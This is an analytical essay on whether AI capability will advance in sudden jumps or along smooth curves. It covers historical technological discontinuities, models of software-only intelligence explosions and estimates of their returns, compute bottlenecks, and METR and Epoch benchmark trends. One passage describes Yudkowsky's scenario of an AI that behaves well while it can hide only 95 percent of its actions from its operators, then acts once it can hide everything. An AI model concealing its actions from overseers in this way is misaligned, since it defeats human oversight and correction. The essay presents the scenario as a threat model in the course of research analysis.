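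In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the record for passenger liners. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts this as 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years but could not fly far enough to affect the transatlantic record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have made the crossing. When aeroplanes' range reached about 1,600 miles, all the improvement in speed since then counted at once. Intercontinental missiles later followed much the same pattern, and Grace thinks someone watching the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted that jump.

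The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a separate list of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show a large, robust jump, though its discussion suggests that even four may be too many. Grace also reports that the average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but that such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. The yearly figure is relevant to whether a jump will happen next year, while the 14 percent is closer to the chance that AI will go from human level to superintelligence in a single jump, though it too comes from the group's selected trends. Roughly one in ten seems a reasonable starting estimate of that chance before looking at AI itself.

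One pattern in the data favours Christiano. Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job had no large jumps. This is what one would expect if progress is smoother where people work directly on the thing being measured. However, six trends is a small sample, and Grace listed whether progress is smoother in such cases as an open question.

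The two AI trends in the study, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, contained no jump equal to ten or more years' progress. This offers limited reassurance, partly because there were only two years of earlier data on image recognition. More importantly, ten years is a lot of progress in AI. The study would not count a system three years ahead of its time, but such a system might well give its owners a decisive lead.

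The number of jumps researchers find also depends on the curve they expect a trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Anyone who already expects AI progress to accelerate hyperbolically will find few jumps in it, even if the progress is alarmingly fast.

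Both sides can still choose comparisons that suit them, as they did in the debate, where Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution and chess programs and Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb and Bitcoin. The study makes this harder to defend. It shows that jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, and that many have identifiable causes, such as a new source of energy or a threshold that a slowly improving machine finally crosses. Applying this to AI still requires deciding whether any of those causes is present, which again depends on the premises of the arguments.

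### Ability and its effects

Yudkowsky has in mind a chain from technology to cognition to impact, in which smooth change in technology can turn into a jump at either link. The premises about criticality, the missing ingredient and overhang all concern capability. If they are true, AI itself improves abruptly. In the argument from evolution, the premise about human power concerns only consequences, so a conclusion about the ability of minds requires a further step. Christiano's reply contains both kinds of claim. His claim that a worse version comes first is about capability, while his claims about its profits and its power to transform the world are about consequences, which law or caution could hold back without slowing the research.

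Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden catastrophe do not require a jump in capability. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. Once it is certain that it can hide everything, it can act. He thinks that as little as two hours of development might separate these two stages. Capability would have risen only slightly in that time, along a smooth curve, and the operators would have seen good behaviour until the end.

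## How self-improvement can run away without a jump

Christiano expects an intelligence explosion to begin without a jump, and a simple model shows how it could. Economists have long used models of this kind to study innovation, and AI researchers have adapted them to the case where software improves software.

### Ten doublings on fixed hardware

Suppose that an AI company has a fixed stock of chips and that AI already does all of its research. Call the total research done so far R, and the efficiency of the company's software A. Efficiency here means how much work the AI gets out of each chip, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. Two equations describe the company:

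- A = R^r
- dR/dt = A

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Each time cumulative research doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. In the other equation, research accumulates at a rate proportional to efficiency, in units that make the constant of proportionality 1.

For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. But the AI also works twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

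At r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last. The AI does that research twice as fast, so it needs only 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.8, the research needed rises 2.38 times with each doubling. Working twice as fast no longer makes up for that, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the path looks like this:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First two doublings | First five | First ten | The tenth alone |
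|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 17 months | 20 months | 8 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 months | 24 months | 38 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 30 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 13 months | 44 months | 148 months | 29 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, which is 20.5 months at r = 2 and 55 months at r = 1.2. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites Davidson's term for this kind of growth on fixed hardware, a "software-only singularity".

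Nobody expects software to become infinitely efficient. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes the infinity to the simple formula, which assumes that diminishing returns are equally strong at every scale and so can never stop A from rising. Real software presumably has a limit, but the formula can't be used to find it.

### A sharp threshold and a smooth path

The threshold is r = 1. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls self-sustaining acceleration. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, which the paper calls fizzling out. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, a case the paper describes as a knife-edge.

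Crossing this threshold is much less dramatic than crossing the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Ten doublings take 52 months with r = 1.05 and 71 months with r = 0.95. Both curves rise smoothly, with no month when an explosion visibly begins. If r crept up past 1 over several years, progress would go from slowing down a little to speeding up a little. Even at r = 0.8, a path described as "fizzling out", software still becomes 1,000 times as efficient in a little over twelve years.

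The paths are also hard to tell apart early on. After one year, software is about 4.4 times as efficient as at the start if r is 1.2, and about 3.6 times as efficient if r is 0.8. Published estimates of how much AI software improves in a year range from 1.5 to 10 times, so nobody could reliably distinguish 4.4 from 3.6. The difference becomes obvious only after several more doublings.

The speed of the process depends on the length of the first doubling as well as on r. Suppose AI does so much more research than the people it replaces that the first doubling takes one month instead of six. Every figure in the table then shrinks by a factor of six, and ten doublings at r = 0.8 take about 25 months. That is only a few months longer than ten doublings take at r = 2 when the first takes six months.

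The start could be shortened. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a longer paper. Proof that r is below 1 would rule out a runaway, but not a few years of extremely fast progress.

### What researchers have measured

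If A = R^r, then efficiency grows r times as fast as cumulative research, so when both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The growth rates are the logarithms of these factors, 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. On these figures, doubling cumulative research makes the software about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress would slow down if that number were below 2.

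Earlier researchers mostly used other kinds of software as stand-ins. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (2024) studied chess programs, which have a long record of progress. At Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) divided the rate of improvement in several areas of software by the growth of research effort. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) then built a model of how quick and how large a software explosion might be, and based their central value on computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) produced estimates for both vision and language models. Tadepalli sets these results side by side:

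| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

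Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges around them allow very different outcomes. If the first doubling takes six months, Davidson and Houlden's range would put the tenth doubling anywhere from 15 months to nearly 9,000 years away. Estimates from the same study can also fall on both sides of 1. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, uses a value of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues as typical across several kinds of software, but their estimate for chess is 0.83.

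Much of the difficulty is in choosing which quantities go into the ratio. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the measure should also include the chips used for research, with each input weighted by its share of spending. They cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With a weight of one third on staff and two thirds on chips, research effort grows about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's figure falls from 1.07 to roughly 0.85.

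The numerator, the yearly gain in efficiency, is even less certain. The figures Cunningham and colleagues collect include 1.5-fold for training small models, threefold for the early, general stage of training, and tenfold for the whole process of making a model. With the same threefold growth in research effort, a 1.5-fold gain implies an r of about 0.4, and a tenfold gain implies about 2.1. Better records from inside the companies would narrow this range a great deal, since outsiders can only guess how much computing power recent models have used.

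The estimates may also be too high. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose paper GovAI's summary condenses, point out that the data come from a period in which computing power grew very fast. Some software ideas help only when there is plenty of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. An estimate that credits the whole gain to software research would therefore overstate what research could do with a fixed stock of chips.

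They raise another problem, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Most estimates of r use training efficiency, the computing power needed to produce a model of a given ability. But the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to *run* the model. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates. Tadepalli tries to avoid this problem by using the falling cost of running a model that achieves a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training.

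In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the same issue by looking at spending. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

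Their conclusion is plausible, but it does not imply that r is below 1. Ideas get harder to find in every row of the first table. Even at r = 2, which produces explosive growth, each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last. r is below 1 only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

### Computing power for experiments

The simple model treats research as thinking, but AI researchers also need to run experiments, which use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. An automated workforce on fixed hardware might have a thousand times as many ideas but no more chips to test them on.

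To see how much this could matter, suppose the model also includes experiments, with labour contributing a third of research effort and experiments two-thirds in economists' standard formula for combining inputs. Doubling labour without increasing the number of experiments then raises research output by only 26 percent. For progress to accelerate, r would have to exceed 3, which is above every central estimate in the table.

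But software progress can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can test an idea on a model of some fixed ability, doubling the efficiency of training halves the compute for each test. The same chips can then run twice as many tests, so the number of experiments keeps pace with labour and the threshold returns to r = 1. If researchers have to test the idea on a model as large as the newest ones, each test needs as many chips as before, and the higher threshold still applies.

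Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found much the same dependence in data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline analysis, labour was a strong substitute for computing power, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion. But they concluded that chips could remain a bottleneck, even after AI had taken over the cognitive work, if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the newest models. Four companies are a small sample, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

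Chan and colleagues list several ways round the bottleneck. Automated researchers might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, or turn to methods that need less computing power. Some improvements to algorithms need no experiments. These replies are reasonable for ideas that work at every size, but weaker for ideas that become worthwhile only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, gives two such breakthroughs: the transformer and the "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of a network for each input). An automated researcher that could run only small experiments might have tried the transformer, seen a modest gain and moved on. A careful researcher could still notice that the gain grew with the size of the model, so small experiments would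 have some use even here.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Another objection is that the argument assumes AI does all of the research. A task that still needs people could hold up everything else, however fast the automated parts become.

In the simple model, quantity can also make up for quality. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research effort is a single number, then enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

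Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so doing a lot of one does not make up for a lack of another. With the baseline values, AI that can do half of the tasks can speed up research by at most a factor of about six, even if AI labour is free and unlimited. For AI that can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is a factor of about 370.

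An explosion then has two conditions: efficiency must pass the familiar test of r > 1, and the ceiling must more than double each time cumulative research doubles. If only efficiency grows fast enough, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck, and if only capability does, the company has to spread a fixed AI workforce over more and more tasks. In this model AI never automates all of the research, but progress can still explode if the human share shrinks fast enough.

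Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates indirectly what share of the work still needs people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines this trend with how work is divided between short and long tasks in METR's collection, and finds that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The estimate includes only the part of the lengthening that comes from better software, which is somewhat less than half. The rest comes from more computing power.

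On these figures, the ceiling doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of cumulative research, well above the threshold, while efficiency doubles only 1.07 times. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges come from noisy historical data. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

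This answers part of the objection about stubborn tasks by assuming that only length makes a task hard, so an AI that can do a ten-hour task can do every shorter one. Yet choosing which problem to work on may take a good researcher ten minutes, and AI might be bad at it for years. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so passing both tests would not remove the previous bottleneck.

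Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way for an acceleration to stall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI is very good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement, as when the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of the possible performance. The likely result is a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until AI has made all the improvements it can in the areas it is good at. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to improve the other areas too.

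### The length of a training run

At r = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days. A company that needs months to train a new model cannot make much use of a research breakthrough every eight days. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, companies might substantially shorten the time between generations, but probably not to almost nothing, because some steps in making an improvement take a minimum amount of time.

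Such a limit greatly slows the most extreme paths, where r is high, but barely affects moderate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that no doubling can take less than three months. At r = 2, ten doublings then take about 34 months instead of 20. At r = 1.2, they take between 39 and 40 months instead of 38, because most of the doublings would take longer than three months anyway.

It also doesn't stop any of them. Efficiency that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year. According to the paper, an explosion should therefore pass through three phases. Progress is exponential while people do all the research, speeds up as AI takes over, and then settles into a much faster exponential at the shortest generation time that machines can manage. Growth would end only when software came near its absolute limit.

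Two replies weaken the objection further. More efficient software can train a model of the same ability in less time, so the limit may fall as progress continues. Some improvements, such as code that lets an existing model run on fewer chips, do not require a new model. A company might also save up several doublings' worth of ideas and use them all in one training run, and progress that looked smooth to its researchers would then reach everyone else in large steps.

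### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026 these arguments moved from technical papers into a public dispute. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, set out the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology has. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

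Smith, the economics writer who published the piece, summarises Naam's main reasons. AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each improvement in AI should speed up research less than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more chips and money. AI progress also showed no sign yet of accelerating.

Naam links his picture of the loop to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures put the loop closer to sustaining itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that an acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents is 9 percent, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong,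 far less than 5 to 10 times. They add that the effect has been growing and that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The gap between 1.7 and 10 suggests that the data are poor. Both numbers also describe a loop in which people still do a lot of the work, while the exponent r concerns what would happen once AI did nearly all of it. The loop could be too weak to run away today and still become strong enough as AI takes over more of the research, even if r never changed.

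Naam's argument from the lack of visible acceleration has held up worst. METR has since reported that progress inside Anthropic sped up over the past year and attributed most of the speedup to AI. His point about short tasks has held up better and is his strongest argument against a runaway within a year or two. His argument from diminishing returns is much less conclusive, for the same reason that applies to Garicano and Imas.

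Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argued the opposite in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel, a podcaster, had until recently put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks this happened because mathematics is checkable. When a computer can check answers, developers can give an AI thousands of rounds of practice. He argues that AI research is checkable too, since a new training method either produces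 a better model or does not.

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks the limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians settle conjectures as a means of understanding their subject, while AI companies mainly want methods that work and will use one that nobody understands. He thinks much progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas already published. One researcher he spoke to believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because its main ingredient was already known.

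Patel answered his critics later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader who used AI at work every day said it was far less capable than the essay implied. Patel largely agreed, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He expects AI to become good at AI research first. That narrow skill would then produce general ability by fitting as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.

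Cindy Wu made a more serious objection. Before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what people want and that the AI cannot cheat on, and Wu regards this as most of the work of building general AI. Patel gave examples of scores that already exist. One is how well a model predicts unseen text, which the early stage of training already aims to improve. Others are how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open problems in mathematics it can solve. He added that good learning methods tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

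Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data for all this practice. Patel had helped fund a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and generating artificial text. That work is done by machine learning researchers, not by experts in every subject. If so, automated researchers could do it too.

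Patel argues persuasively that AI research has answers a machine can check, but he says less about how much time and computing power the checking takes. A computer can check a proof with very little of either, so an AI can try thousands of approaches to a theorem. Finding out whether a new design improves a large model may take thousands of chips and several weeks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is quick and needs little computing power, for instance in making models cheaper to run, and least with new designs. The analogy with mathematics therefore supports a rapid acceleration in parts of AI research. Whether it extends to the rest depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

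In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, lead author of the chess study and now at Google DeepMind, described a scenario close to the simple model. The pool of chips is fixed and the amount of real-world data is roughly fixed, but AI uses both more and more efficiently until something like ten years of progress has taken place in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 percent.

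Erdil did not claim to know of a bottleneck that would prevent the explosion, but he thinks the evidence is too thin to justify high confidence that it will happen. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 the next most likely years. Progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, though he is less sure of this. Today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing, would disappear fairly soon afterwards.

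Moderate disagreements about each step in a chain like this can leave people as far apart as Erdil and Kokotajlo. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance to full automation within three years, and another 75 percent to an explosion following from it, puts the chance of both at 56 percent. With 40 percent at each step, it is 16 percent. These figures are illustrative and are not Erdil's or Kokotajlo's own. AI researchers as a group seem to be closer to Erdil. In a survey that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching human level, assuming that they do reach it.

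Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought the gap between their probabilities was smaller than it sounds, since a 10 to 20 percent chance of something this drastic is already enough to justify a plan. Part of the gap may also come from differences in what they count as an explosion. For Erdil, the loop has to continue through many factors of ten before it stops. A loop that accelerated for three or four doublings and then ran short of chips for experiments would not qualify, even though r would have been above 1 for a time and software would have become about ten times as efficient.

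## Whether capability has so far moved in steps or along a curve

The equations for runaway improvement describe AI doing research almost alone, which nobody has observed yet. But several years of data show how AI improved while people did most of the research. Whether those data show jumps depends heavily on how one measures ability and when companies release their models.

### Why releases make a staircase

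A company works on a model for months and then releases it on a single day, so the best score available to the public rises in steps even if the research advances a little every day. Suppose a company's methods improve steadily by 12 points a year on some test. Each new model will gain 2 points if the company releases one every two months, but 12 points if it releases one a year.

Those 12 points would be a jump only if they came early, for instance after two months instead of a year.

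### One improvement, three shapes

Even if a new model came out every day, the choice of measure could create or hide a jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an AI passes only if it gets all of them right, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time passes about 12 percent of its attempts (0.9^20). At 99 percent per step, it passes about 82 percent. The same improvement is therefore a gain of nine percentage points when measured by step and about 70 when measured by whole task.

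In the next example, the AI halves its error rate every year:

| Year | Steps it gets right | 20-step tasks it passes | Length of task it passes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 3 | 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% | 27 steps |
| 5 | 98.75% | 78% | 55 steps |

The AI's success rate per step seems to be levelling off, since the yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to just over 1. The pass rate for the whole task climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The length of task the AI can handle doubles every year, which looks like explosive growth. All three columns describe the same AI, and which one is useful depends on what people want from it. The per-step rate matters most if a person checks every step, and the pass rate matters most if nobody checks anything until the end. Longer tasks also take more years to come within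 reach, and in year 5 this AI would still fail a 200-step task 92 percent of the time.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had a version of this argument in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero at adding and multiplying short numbers, and scores jumped at that size. These findings seemed to support people who expected dangerous abilities to appear without warning.

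Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They pointed out that the arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image models simply by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

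Schaeffer and his co-authors were right about most of the examples, and Wei's group had itself noted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. But calling the jumps a "mirage" makes the result sound more comforting than it is. Strict scoring can match what users need, since an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit is useless. Forecasters could have predicted the ability only if they had known which smoother score to watch and how high it had to rise. A few jumps also remained under smoother scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found some tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

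In the 2025 paper *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found another way for smooth change to look sudden. They trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks, varying only the random numbers that training starts from. The results fell into two groups, because some copies learned the general rule and others never did. The chance of learning the rule rose gradually with model size. A company that can afford only one training run of its largest model may therefore see complete failure at one size and success at the next, even if the chance of success has risen only from 30 to 60 percent.

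The largest models showed little sign of sudden jumps in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much larger training runs might produce AI able to do eight-hour programming tasks by August. Companies carried out several runs much larger than GPT-4's, and progress sped up somewhat, but there was no very large jump. GPT-5 managed tasks of a little over two hours.

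### Time horizons

Those hours come from METR, whose measure is the most widely quoted evidence on the shape of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a large set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. An AI then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50 percent.

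A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty. It doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours (it usually finishes much sooner) or that it succeeds half the time on each two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated how quickly horizons double:

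| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting date. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and doubling every 89 days by about 17. If growth were exponential at a constant rate, the starting date would make no difference, so progress seems to have sped up around 2024.

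The table also shows how much depends on the tasks. From 2023 onwards, a change in the set shortened the doubling time by a fifth, because estimates for GPT-4 fell by a third or more while those for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. (The first row hardly tests this, since METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, autumn 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, since some of those times come from a few attempts or from guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope of the trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular model was a jump.

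Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between the spring of 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the speedup since 2024 may therefore be due to the tasks rather than to faster improvement in AI. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

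### The Capabilities Index and eight curves

A second long-run measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, avoids dependence on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Its statistics resemble those behind school examinations, which estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together from which pupils pass which questions. Harder benchmarks can be added as models master the existing ones, so the index has no fixed ceiling. However, its points have no meaning outside the index, which makes a gain of eight points harder to picture than a two-hour task.

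Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Scores therefore rose 20 points in about 14 months, then 24 points in about 15. Judged by these three models alone, the rise has been close to a straight line, getting slightly steeper.

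An average score can hide steps in the individual skills it combines. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set an overall record of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. It also set a mathematics record of 170, but it scored 164 on software, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so the software record did not advance.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests the shape of progress more formally by comparing eight curves on four measures. The curves range from a straight line, through kinds of gradual acceleration, to a hyperbola, the mathematical form of a singularity. The measures are the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools.

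A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores. It fitted the curve to the early models only, compared the predictions with the scores of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases with a sloping line so that a company could not appear to improve faster just by releasing models more often.

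Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictor for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which companies introduced in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, probably because companies had not trained their models for such tight constraints and because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models in which to detect a change.

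The best description of recent history therefore includes both a step and a curve. Two straight lines predicted best, but several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well and imply a very different future. If the two lines are right, progress will continue at its present, faster pace. If an exponential fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon is right, the doubling time will keep shrinking. The data up to April were not enough to tell which was right.

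All three measures that accelerated also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training is easiest, so they might agree because they share a bias. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry. People write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks, which might produce straight lines whatever the underlying progress looked like.

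### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was two months old. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Capabilities Index, which includes internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining just under 16 points a year, so the new model made about six months of progress in two, which put it four months ahead of the trend. That is far less than the ten years AI Impacts set as the minimum for a jump in other technologies.

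Anthropic also estimated how much the slope had changed. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure rests on hardly any data after the change, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

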